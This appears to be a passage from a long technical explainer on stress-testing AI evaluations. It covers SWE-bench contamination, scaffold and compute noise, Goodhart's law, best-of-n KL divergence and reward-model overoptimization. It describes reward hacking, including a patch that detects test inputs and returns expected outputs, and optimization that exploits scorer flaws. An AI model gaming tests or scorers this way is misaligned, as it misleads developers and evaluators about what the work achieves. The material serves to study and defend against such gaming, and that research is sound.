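# Stress-testing AI evaluations under distribution shift, adversarial inputs and strong optimization

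## What an evaluation pipeline measures and three ways to stress it

An AI evaluation is a procedure for scoring an AI system on some ability or tendency, such as how well it writes software or how often it states falsehoods. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers and regulators use them to decide what a system is fit for. Nearly all of these people care about something harder to measure than the score, so the score can go up while the thing they care about stays the same or gets worse. Stress-testing an evaluation means finding out when that happens.

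An evaluation pipeline is everything used to produce a model's reported score. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified is a good example because several groups have examined it closely. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a more reliable test of whether models can solve real software problems. OpenAI has since stopped using it, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen its material in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, is a simpler pipeline for comparison.

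### From test items to a reported score

Each of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified combines a real bug report from one of twelve open-source Python projects with the code change that fixed the bug. The benchmark's builders chose the projects, the period and the filter, and each choice limits the conclusions the score can support. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that the web framework Django supplies nearly half the items and that half the issues date from 2020 or earlier. An experienced engineer could fix about 90% of the issues in under an hour. All the material is public, so models have probably trained on much of it. Evaluators also don't always run all 500 items. Epoch AI runs only the 484 that work on its machines, and OpenAI ran 477 when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models.

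The prompt comes next. In SWE-bench Verified, the model gets the code as it stood before the fix and the text of the bug report. In GPQA-Diamond, it gets a question, four options and an instruction that evaluators can word as they like. Epoch AI compared four software libraries and found that each used a different setup. Two include an instruction to think step by step, and the default temperature (a setting for how random the output is) ranges from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI ran one open model, gpt-oss, under different prompts and temperatures, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, that spread was not statistically significant.

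The harness is the software and settings that present items to a model and collect its answers. It does little for a multiple-choice question. For a coding task, it gives the model tools to search files, edit code and run commands. Engineers call this layer the scaffold. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

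Computing resources also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on another coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which engineers changed only the computing resources and kept the model, agent software and tasks the same. Success rates rose by 6 percentage points between the strictest setup and the uncapped one. Part of the rise came from fewer crashes. But above roughly three times the recommended resources, agents also began to solve tasks they had previously failed, because they could now install large packages or run test suites that needed a lot of memory. The memory limit had therefore changed which working styles succeeded on the benchmark. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

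The scorer grades each answer. For GPQA-Diamond, a string match that extracts the model's chosen letter is enough. SWE-bench Verified runs tests that failed because of the bug and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. Other benchmarks use an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades another model's answers, or a reward model, which developers train on preference data to give any answer a numerical score.

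Scorers can be too strict or too lenient. OpenAI points out that tests from a pull request (a proposed code change) can be too strict because they were written to check one specific change. Brand and Denain cite a bug report that mentions only negative hours, though the tests also check negative minutes. A patch can also pass every test and still introduce a bug.

Aggregating results into a score involves choices. Evaluators decide whether a crashed run counts as a failure, whether Django should make up half the total, and whether a model gets one attempt per item or several. Some scaffolds generate several patches and submit the best, which raises both the score and the cost. Brand and Denain recommend watching the single-attempt score because it is closer to what users of coding tools experience.

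### Proxy score and true score

The pipeline produces a proxy score. The true score is the quality that the proxy stands for, which someone has to define. For SWE-bench Verified, a reasonable choice is whether a project's maintainers would accept the patch. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects review 296 AI-written patches without telling them where each patch came from. Most of the patches had passed the tests. On average, the acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed.

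This true score is also noisy. The maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Without that correction, the gap is about 35 points. METR also warns that the gap does not measure what the models could do at their best, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors revise their work. Still, overly strict reviewers are unlikely to explain the whole gap, which appears in all three projects and is about nine times its standard error, although that error excludes the uncertainty in the 68%.

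### Three stresses

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a pipeline was validated on and the cases it is used on. Project developers wrote the SWE-bench tests to accompany human fixes, which passed the tests and which maintainers accepted. When AI models wrote the patches instead, METR found that maintainers would send back many that passed the same tests. A company with private code in another programming language faces a further shift, which METR's study does not measure.

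An adversarial input is one that somebody built to fool the scorer. For example, a patch could check for the test inputs and return the expected outputs without fixing anything. Running the tests on patches written in good faith, however many, would not show whether the tests catch this kind.

Optimization pressure is how hard people push to raise the proxy score, whether by training models or by selecting among models or answers. It doesn't require any intent to deceive. For example, a model might write a thousand patches and a script might keep the one with the highest score. If even one patch happens to exploit a flaw in the scorer, the script will tend to keep it. Getting a high proxy score without doing the intended work is usually called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that it gets worse with pressure because strong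 optimization moves outputs into regions that were rare in the scorer's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. This means optimization pressure also causes distribution shift.

A pipeline can do well under one stress and badly under another. On GPQA-Diamond, changing the prompt barely moved the score, and persuasive prose cannot affect a scorer that only matches a single letter. But a model that has memorised the answer key gets full marks. In a small check by METR, the SWE-bench tests rejected valid patches on only one of 27 issues, but that result alone doesn't show that the scorer is sound.

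### Counting optimization pressure

To say that a metric fails under optimization pressure, we need a way to measure that pressure. The simplest measure is the n in best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. In training, people count steps. On a public leaderboard, the natural measure is the number of variants a developer scored before choosing which to publish, but outsiders often cannot see that number.

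KL divergence is a more general measure. It gives, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), how far an optimized model's outputs have moved from the original model's. To compute it, one takes the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become and averages over the optimized model's outputs. The usual formula for best-of-n is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive the KL divergence by ranking all possible answers by proxy score and giving each a position u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), so that an ordinary draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The highest of n draws then has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

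In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the original policy is zero with one draw and 1.4 nats with ten. It is about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and about 10 at n = 60,000, so sixty times as many draws add only about four nats. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) chose a curve using data up to n = 1,000 and tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

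Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence, though much of the literature had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is an upper limit on the probability of any single output, so the formula is close when n²δ is far below 1. Long free-form answers usually meet that condition, but a single multiple-choice letter does not. Ties also make the formula inaccurate. If half of a model's patches pass a pass-or-fail test suite, choosing at random among those that pass gives a divergence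 of at most log 2, however many patches the model writes.

KL divergence is also misleading as a way to compare methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which changes the model step by step, uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. Without a KL penalty, KL grew in their runs roughly with the square of the number of training steps. A change that affects neither score can add KL, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding hardly any. Ten nats therefore represents a different amount of pressure in each method. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the true score against the proxy score instead of KL.

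The aim of this counting is to find the failure budget, the amount of pressure beyond which the true score stops rising and starts to fall. Researchers use the term overoptimization for the range past that point, where the proxy score keeps rising while the true score falls.

### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The general principle is Goodhart's law. In 1975, writing about British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Neither version explains how the collapse happens, which determines the remedy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

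In the regressional kind, which affects every inexact measure, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for luck. Suppose a developer scores 20 equally good variants of a model on a benchmark where chance moves each result by about 2 points (one standard deviation). The highest score will average nearly 4 points above the variants' true score.

The extremal kind arises when selection pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. In Gao and colleagues' example, a reward model trained on data where longer answers were always better will keep giving higher scores to longer answers past the point where length helps.

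Length also illustrates the causal kind. Informative answers tend to be long, so length predicts quality, but length doesn't cause quality. Training a model to write more therefore produces longer answers that are no more informative. The correlation between length and quality can fail this way even at ordinary lengths.

The adversarial kind occurs only when a second party has its own goals. A benchmark's maintainers want to know which model writes the best code, but a developer may want first place, and can get closer to it by training on the public issues or tuning a scaffold to those twelve projects. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to the (possibly apocryphal) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

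These kinds often occur together, and symptoms alone are not enough to tell them apart. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats the four as candidate explanations, each of which needs evidence of its own mechanism. Some of that evidence is easy to get. Rerunning the winning submission shows how much of its lead was luck, and padding answers without adding content shows whether the scorer rewards length.

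### Sensitivity analysis and stress testing

In a sensitivity analysis, an evaluator varies choices that a reasonable person could have made differently and records how much the score changes. Anthropic did this with computing resources and concluded that leaderboard differences below 3 percentage points deserve skepticism until the setups are documented and matched. In a stress test, the evaluator looks for conditions under which the proxy score and the true score diverge. This requires some access to the true score, which METR had to pay maintainers to get.

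Evaluators need both, because a benchmark could return the same score under every prompt and on every machine and still give credit to patches that no maintainer wants. Statistical indices that divide a score's variance among the evaluation settings cannot detect a flaw that every setting shares. Conversely, a score that changes by 6 points with the memory limit may be accurate at each limit, because agents with more memory do solve more of the tasks.

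Evidence on where scores fail comes from mathematical theory, experiments in which researchers know the true score, and controlled changes to the test setup. It also comes from audits against human labels, deliberate attacks, failures in published evaluations, and statistical forecasts of rare events. These sources differ considerably in strength. For example, a theorem holds only under its assumptions, and a failed attack is only weak evidence that a different attacker would fail too.

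## What theory says about optimizing an imperfect measure

Suppose every answer has a true score X, and its measured score is X plus an error Z. Most theoretical results on overoptimization depend on how often Z takes extreme values and whether Z is independent of X.

### Independent normal noise

The simplest model takes X and Z to be independent and normal, each with mean zero. An evaluator sees only the proxy score u = X + Z and wants the average true score of the answers that received it. Among those answers, a true score of x has a density proportional to

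exp(−x² / 2Var(X)) × exp(−(u − x)² / 2Var(Z))

The exponent is quadratic in x, so this is another normal curve, and its mean sits at its peak. The peak is where x/Var(X) = (u − x)/Var(Z). Solving for x gives

average true score given u = u × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the true score has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25, the shrinkage factor is 0.8, so an answer with a proxy score of 3 has an expected true score of 2.4. When we pick the answer with the highest proxy score out of ten, its proxy score averages 1.72 and its true score averages 1.38. When we pick from 1,000, the averages are 3.62 and 2.90. The gap between the two roughly doubles, but the true score keeps rising because the shrinkage factor is always positive.

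Noise of this kind therefore makes the true score rise less than the measured score, but never makes the true score fall. Gao and colleagues used the same formula to interpret their experiments, in which the true score did fall. They concluded that either the noise had a different distribution or another mechanism was involved, and they mainly suspected the extremal kind of Goodhart's law.

### Heavy tails

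An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds z shrinks more slowly than e^(−tz) for every positive t. Extreme errors are then rare, but less rare than under a normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how heavy-tailed errors affect a standard safeguard. Developers who train a model against a reward model usually subtract from the reward a penalty for KL divergence from the original model, hoping to keep outputs where the reward model is accurate.

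Suppose the errors average zero and a new policy (a way of choosing outputs) copies the original model 99.9% of the time. The other 0.1% of the time, it picks outputs whose error exceeds 10,000. These outputs raise the mean proxy score by at least 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. If the original model produces such outputs with probability q, the new policy's KL divergence from it is close to 0.001 × log(0.001/q) − 0.001.

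If the chance of an error above z is z⁻², then q is 10⁻⁸ and the change requires a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats. If errors are standard normal, log q is about −50 million and the same change requires about 50,000 nats. For comparison, best-of-1,000 sampling produces a KL divergence of 5.9 nats.

With heavy-tailed errors, the gain per unit of KL divergence grows as the outputs get more extreme. Picking errors above a million with probability 0.00001 also gains at least 10, with a divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed proxy score, there are policies with a mean proxy score as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. If the true score has light tails, a divergence that small barely changes its mean. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. Training may not produce these policies, and Kwa and colleagues think it more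 likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow.

The same problem can arise outside the KL setting, when someone keeps only answers whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the true score's, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true score back to that of the original model. Heavy-tailed noise can therefore make the average true score rise and then fall, but not below its starting point, because with independent errors a better answer is always at least as likely to clear the threshold as a worse one. The same reasoning applies to best-of-n. A true score that ends up below where it began is therefore a sign that the errors depend on quality.

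Kwa and colleagues showed that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true score, and the true score has no ceiling, loosening the KL penalty lets the true score grow without limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises related work showing that optimization stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, and becomes useless or harmful as the error's tail gets heavier. Those proofs cover particular families of distributions.

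Kwa and colleagues then examined two reward models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and the mid-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential curves and computed the Hill estimator, a statistic that stabilizes when a tail is heavy. The small model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

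Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would raise the mean reward by less than 0.03. They concluded that the reward models' score distributions are consistent with light tails.

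That is only partly reassuring. They measured the tail of the reward, not the tail of the error, which nobody can compute without the true score. A sample of 16,000 also gives little information about outputs rarer than one in 16,000, which Gao and colleagues could reach by selecting the best of as many as 60,000.

A pass rate or a grade from 1 to 10 has a ceiling, so it cannot be heavy-tailed. Developers can cap other rewards too, but this sometimes introduces a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would ignore huge gains and losses if its developers capped the reward.

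### Errors that depend on quality

The fall in the true score that Gao and colleagues found needs explaining if reward models have light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors were not independent of the true score, since outputs with large errors may have features that people dislike. They allow for other explanations, including that OpenAI's reward models had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

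A scorer can be right on average at every level of quality and still fail this way. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true scores follow a standard normal curve. The scorer grades an answer perfectly if its true score is outside the range −1 to 1, and otherwise adds a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 2. Answers with a proxy score of 1.5 have an average true score of about 0.9. At a proxy score of 4, the average is only about 0.3, because nearly all of those answers have true scores between −1 and 1 and received a large positive error.

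Kwa and colleagues state that the average true score approaches 0 as selection gets harder. The correct limit is 1, since the middling answers with true scores closest to 1 need the least luck to get a very high proxy score. Their point still holds, because the average true score would have grown without limit if the errors had been independent.

Tasks with right and wrong answers make the mechanism easier to see. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both groups have normal scores, the highest of n draws lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above its group's mean. When wrong answers vary more, their maximum climbs faster and eventually overtakes, even if right answers score better on average.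 Setting the two maxima equal gives

n* = exp( (μ_right − μ_wrong)² / 2(σ_wrong − σ_right)² )

where μ is a group's mean and σ its standard deviation. With means 2 points apart and standard deviations of 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, n* is e⁸, or about 3,000. The formula gives a rough scale for the turnover, not the exact n with the highest accuracy.

Yano and colleagues tested this theory with six reward models on mathematics and programming problems, using 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Across the settings they report, right answers had a higher mean reward than wrong answers, but the rewards for wrong answers often had a larger variance. In some settings, best-of-n accuracy levelled off or fell as n grew, even though the chance that at least one of the n answers was right kept rising.

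Accuracy rises from one draw to two if a right answer scores higher than a wrong one more than half the time. With enough draws, the selected answer tends to come from whichever group, right or wrong, has the stronger upper tail of scores. These conditions don't determine how many times accuracy switches between rising and falling along the way.

### One peak or several

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, claim to settle that as well. Rank answers by proxy percentile u, from 0 to 1, and let r(u) be the true score at that percentile. Best-of-n picks a percentile with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the expected true score is

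f(n) = ∫ r(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

They prove that if r is non-negative and has an upper limit, f either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. The slope of r at the two ends of the proxy range determines which of four regimes applies. If r rises at both ends, more selection always helps, and if it falls at both ends, more selection always hurts. If r rises at the bottom and falls at the top, f peaks once and then declines, which is reward hacking. If r falls at the bottom and rises at the top, f declines and then recovers, which they call "reward grokking".

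As stated, the theorem is false. Let the true score be 0 for answers up to the 50th percentile, 1 from the 50th to the 90th, 0 from the 90th to the 99th, and 1 above that. This could happen if a scorer gave its top marks to complete solutions and slightly lower marks to confident fakes. The expected true score is the chance that the best answer lands in one of the two good bands:

f(n) = (0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ) + (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

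| Draws (n) | 1 | 4 | 20 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true score | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.99 |

The curve has a peak at three draws and a trough at 25, so it changes direction twice. Slightly smoothing the steps in r would not affect this.

Khalaf and colleagues misapply a theorem of the mathematician Samuel Karlin. The theorem limits how often an integral can change sign as n varies, given how often the function inside it changes sign. It holds only if that function does not depend on n, but Khalaf and colleagues apply it to r(u) × (1/n + log u), which does.

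A condition on the true score repairs the argument. If r is smooth, integrating by parts and then differentiating with respect to n gives

f′(n) = ∫ r′(u) · (−log u) · uⁿ du

The part multiplying uⁿ now stays fixed and has the same sign as r′, so Karlin's result applies. The best-of-n curve therefore changes direction at most as many times as the true score does along the proxy percentiles. If r changes direction at most once, the curve has at most one peak or trough. Khalaf and colleagues' synthetic experiment meets this condition because they made the proxy equal to the true score except in a top slice, where they reversed the relationship.

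Anyone searching for the peak should therefore check that there is only one. HedgeTune, the tuning algorithm that Khalaf and colleagues propose, looks for a point where the slope is zero, and in the example above the slope is zero at the trough as well as the peak. Stopping at the first decline would be safe, but it would give an expected score of 0.63 instead of 0.99. The opposite error is just as possible, because a curve that is still climbing at n = 500 may fall later.

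The better check is to plot the true score against the proxy percentile and count how many times the curve changes direction. This requires true scores for answers near the top of the proxy range. At n = 500, half of the selected answers come from the top 0.14% of that range, and a random sample of 1,000 answers contains only one or two from that top 0.14%.

### When maximizing a proxy does harm

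*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Across all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases, where one of the rewards is constant or the two rank every policy identically. This is because expected reward is a sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, weighted by the reward for doing so. If the proxy's weights and the true reward's weights differ in more than scale, some change of policy will raise one sum and lower the other.

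For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues showed that non-trivial unhackable pairs of reward functions do exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition their proof needed, that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line, and calls the correction minor. So a benchmark might rank five finished models correctly and still be a bad training target, because training searches a far larger set of policies.

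Calling a proxy hackable only means that harm is possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a model in 2020 to explain when harm happens. In their model, people value several features of the world, resources are limited, and the proxy covers only some of those features. Maximizing the proxy then drives every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible value, because an optimizer could otherwise lower that feature further and use the freed resources to increase one the proxy includes.

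*Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophy paper on this model, works through a case with two features, x and y. The true utility is x + y, but the proxy is x alone. Neither feature can go below zero, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximizing the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so the true utility is about 4.25. That is worse for someone who started at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but slightly better for someone who started at (2, 2), with a utility of 4.

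Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for harm is a technical one called Compactness. Roughly, it means that changing the features far enough in any direction either breaks the resource limit or pushes utility below any chosen level. They proved that, under this condition, optimizing the proxy reduces utility by any chosen amount, provided that some neglected feature can fall far enough.

Neth objects to both parts. Features often have minimum values that stop the decline early, as happened to the person who started at (2, 2). Compactness also excludes every utility function with a lowest value, though proxies plainly fail in such cases too. The second objection matters for AI evaluation because the true score is often a percentage, such as the share of patches that maintainers would accept, and Compactness can never hold for a score that cannot go below zero.

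Neth offers two replacements. Minimal Balance requires every best achievable state to have at least one neglected feature above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then misses the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present. Actual Balance, which is stronger, requires that some neglected feature is above its minimum today and that every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy then makes things worse than they are today. The point (3, 3) meets this condition, but (2, 2) does not. Training a coding model all the way to the maximum of a test-based score does harm if a patch that passes every test but is as unreadable as possible would be worse than what the model writes now.

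These results describe the eventual outcome of optimization. Neth points out that they don't establish how quickly it arrives, so the proxy may be useful for a long time before then. In the model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the outcome similarly depends on how capable the optimizer is. A sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe by maximizing a proxy that contains limited information about the true goal, but if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough, maximizing some such proxy improves on the present situation. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law.

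One remedy Neth considers is to stop optimizing once the true score starts falling, then look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether the true score is rising or falling, but an evaluator still has to find that out from something other than the proxy.

### What the formulas need from a particular scorer

None of this mathematics establishes how the errors of a given reward model or test suite behave in the far tail, how they depend on quality, or which features the measure leaves out. The answers can be very sensitive to those facts. Suppose again that right and wrong answers have normally distributed scores with means 2 points apart, and standard deviations of 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. The reward model then scores a right answer above a wrong one 87% of the time. If the standard deviation for wrong answers rises to 1.75, that figure drops only to 84%, but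 the estimated turnover falls from about 3,000 draws to about 35.

These two reward models would score nearly the same on an ordinary accuracy test. Fifty labelled wrong answers would barely separate them either, because their standard deviations differ by 0.25 and the standard error on each would be between 0.15 and 0.18. The larger estimate also depends on the scores staying normally distributed at the one-in-3,000 level, which fifty labels are too few to check.

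## Experiments in which the true score is known

To see how a real scorer's errors behave under heavy selection, researchers need true scores for a very large number of answers, including rare ones that only strong optimization finds. Human labels are too expensive for this, because fitting a curve of quality against optimization pressure takes many points, and each point takes many judgments. Gao and colleagues used a second reward model instead of human labelers, and later researchers have reused their design.

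### The gold-standard design

Gao and colleagues started from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences for its InstructGPT models. They treated the score from this "gold model" as the truth. The policy, a language model, wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts. The gold model labelled 100,000 of these pairs, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the labelled pairs and kept the rest for validation.

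They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, without using the gold model. They scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model, on a scale where 0 is the original policy's average and one unit is a standard deviation of gold scores.

The curves Gao and colleagues obtained are averages over many prompts, and the curve for a single prompt can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy selected "A sponge" with 10 draws, an answer about a tornado with 100 to 1,000 draws, and an answer about a pothole with 30,000. The gold score fell and then rose again.

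### Two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score R follows one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method, the proxy and its training data. Roughly, α determines how fast the true score rises at first, and β determines how strongly it later declines. Gao and colleagues suggest that regressional error lowers α and that β mostly reflects extremal error.

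The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so

d* = α/(2β)

and the true score there is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the peak's location, not its height.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

and the true score there is βd*.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The true score peaks at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 draws, where it has risen by 1.25 standard deviations. The curve is very flat around that point. At 60,000 draws, about forty times as many, the gain is still 1.16, only 7% below the peak. The flatness also makes the peak hard to locate. If β were 0.18 instead of 0.2, the peak would move to 7.7 nats, or about 6,100 draws.

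The reinforcement learning peak is even more sensitive because it depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at 20 nats, and lowering β by 10%, to 0.36, moves it to 35 nats.

Both formulas are empirical fits with limitations. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it is probably wrong near the start, though a version without that defect extrapolated substantially worse. The best-of-n curve is a parabola with a single peak, so fitting it cannot reveal a second rise. Some imperfect proxies produce no decline in the true score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that adds the same constant to every answer's true score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks the answers correctly, so stronger selection cannot lower the true score.

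The best evidence for the parabola is that Gao and colleagues chose it before they extended best-of-n from 1,000 draws to 60,000, and the new gold scores came out close to what it predicted. The reinforcement learning formula had an easier test, since they fitted it to the low-KL part of runs whose later parts they had already seen.

The proxy score was harder to model. None of the formulas tried fitted it well, and extrapolations to higher KL were systematically too low. This is a problem for anyone without a gold model, because they can track only the proxy score.

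### What moves the peak

With the policy and the data held fixed, larger proxies did better under both methods. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fit every size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. These trends let Gao and colleagues predict the peak score for a proxy of a given size.

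More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though the constants followed less regular trends. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the data made little difference. Random guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. Proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons reached 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

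Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss hold up equally well under optimization, regardless of how each reached that loss. This would be convenient, because validation loss is easy to measure. But all their proxies shared one architecture and one source of labels, and the normal-noise example above shows that two scorers with almost the same accuracy can have very different turnover points.

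A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues warn that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that are.

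In reinforcement learning, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score reached at a given KL but not the gold score. The penalty made training settle at a lower KL, as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

For a given method, the gold score peaked at a consistent KL, but the figure for best-of-n does not apply to reinforcement learning, which uses more KL. In *Lecture 9* of his course on training with human feedback, Lambert puts the difference in these experiments at about tenfold. A budget of 6 nats measured with best-of-n would therefore stop a reinforcement learning run long before its peak. Reinforcement learning also reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n.

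### How much pressure the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find a formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one, starting from a simplified model. Every possible answer has a gold score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A given answer suits a given prompt with probability p. A developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers and picks a policy at most K nats from a base policy that knows nothing about the scores. The average gain over the base policy is then at most

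σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The gain is proportional to σ because selection can't improve the score if all answers are equally good. It is also limited by optimization pressure, measured by K, the policy's distance from the base in nats. By a standard inequality, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and choosing t to minimize this bound gives σ√(2K). The bound is fairly tight. At 5.9 nats, the figure for best-of-1,000, it allows a gain of 3.44σ, while a perfect scorer choosing from 1,000 normal draws would gain 3.24σ.

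The other term is the limit set by the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the expected score of each is just the average. The 1 represents the option of choosing one of these instead. The logarithm again comes from the highest of m normal draws, which is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

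If σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 300,000, then 2pM is 6,000 and the data term is about 8.7 nats. The gain cannot exceed 4.17 standard deviations, however hard the developer optimizes. Best-of-n reaches 8.7 nats at about 16,000 draws. Ten times as much data would raise the data term to 11 nats, but it would raise the maximum gain to only 4.69 standard deviations.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that some dataset and proxy achieve a gain of roughly σ√(2 min{K, log(p√M)}) when both terms are large. They describe the two bounds as within a factor of √2 of each other, which holds in the limit for a fixed p, but the bounds can be much further apart when p is small. In the example just given, the corresponding data term is only about 2 nats, even with the slightly more generous √(2M) of their formal theorem, so the bounds differ by a factor of about 2. An evaluator would also need a value for p, which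 Aouad and colleagues call a stylized measure of how far preference data carries over between prompts. The theory is therefore more useful for estimating how a budget grows with data than for setting its size.

Their bound flattens out, whereas Gao and colleagues' curve turns down, because the bound limits the gain that any use of the data could achieve, while the curve comes from particular neural networks. In the proof that this gain is attainable, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each answer's gold score given the comparisons, so the average proxy score of any policy equals its average gold score. With such a proxy, more pressure stops helping past the data term but cannot hurt. The networks that Gao and colleagues measured give worse estimates as the policy moves away from the answers they were trained on, so the gold score under a real proxy can fall at a pressure where the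 bound is still rising.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model built on Meta's Llama, and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each trained proxy, they ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score reached at any n. They repeated this with exponential tilting, an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights the same sampled answers by their proxy scores.

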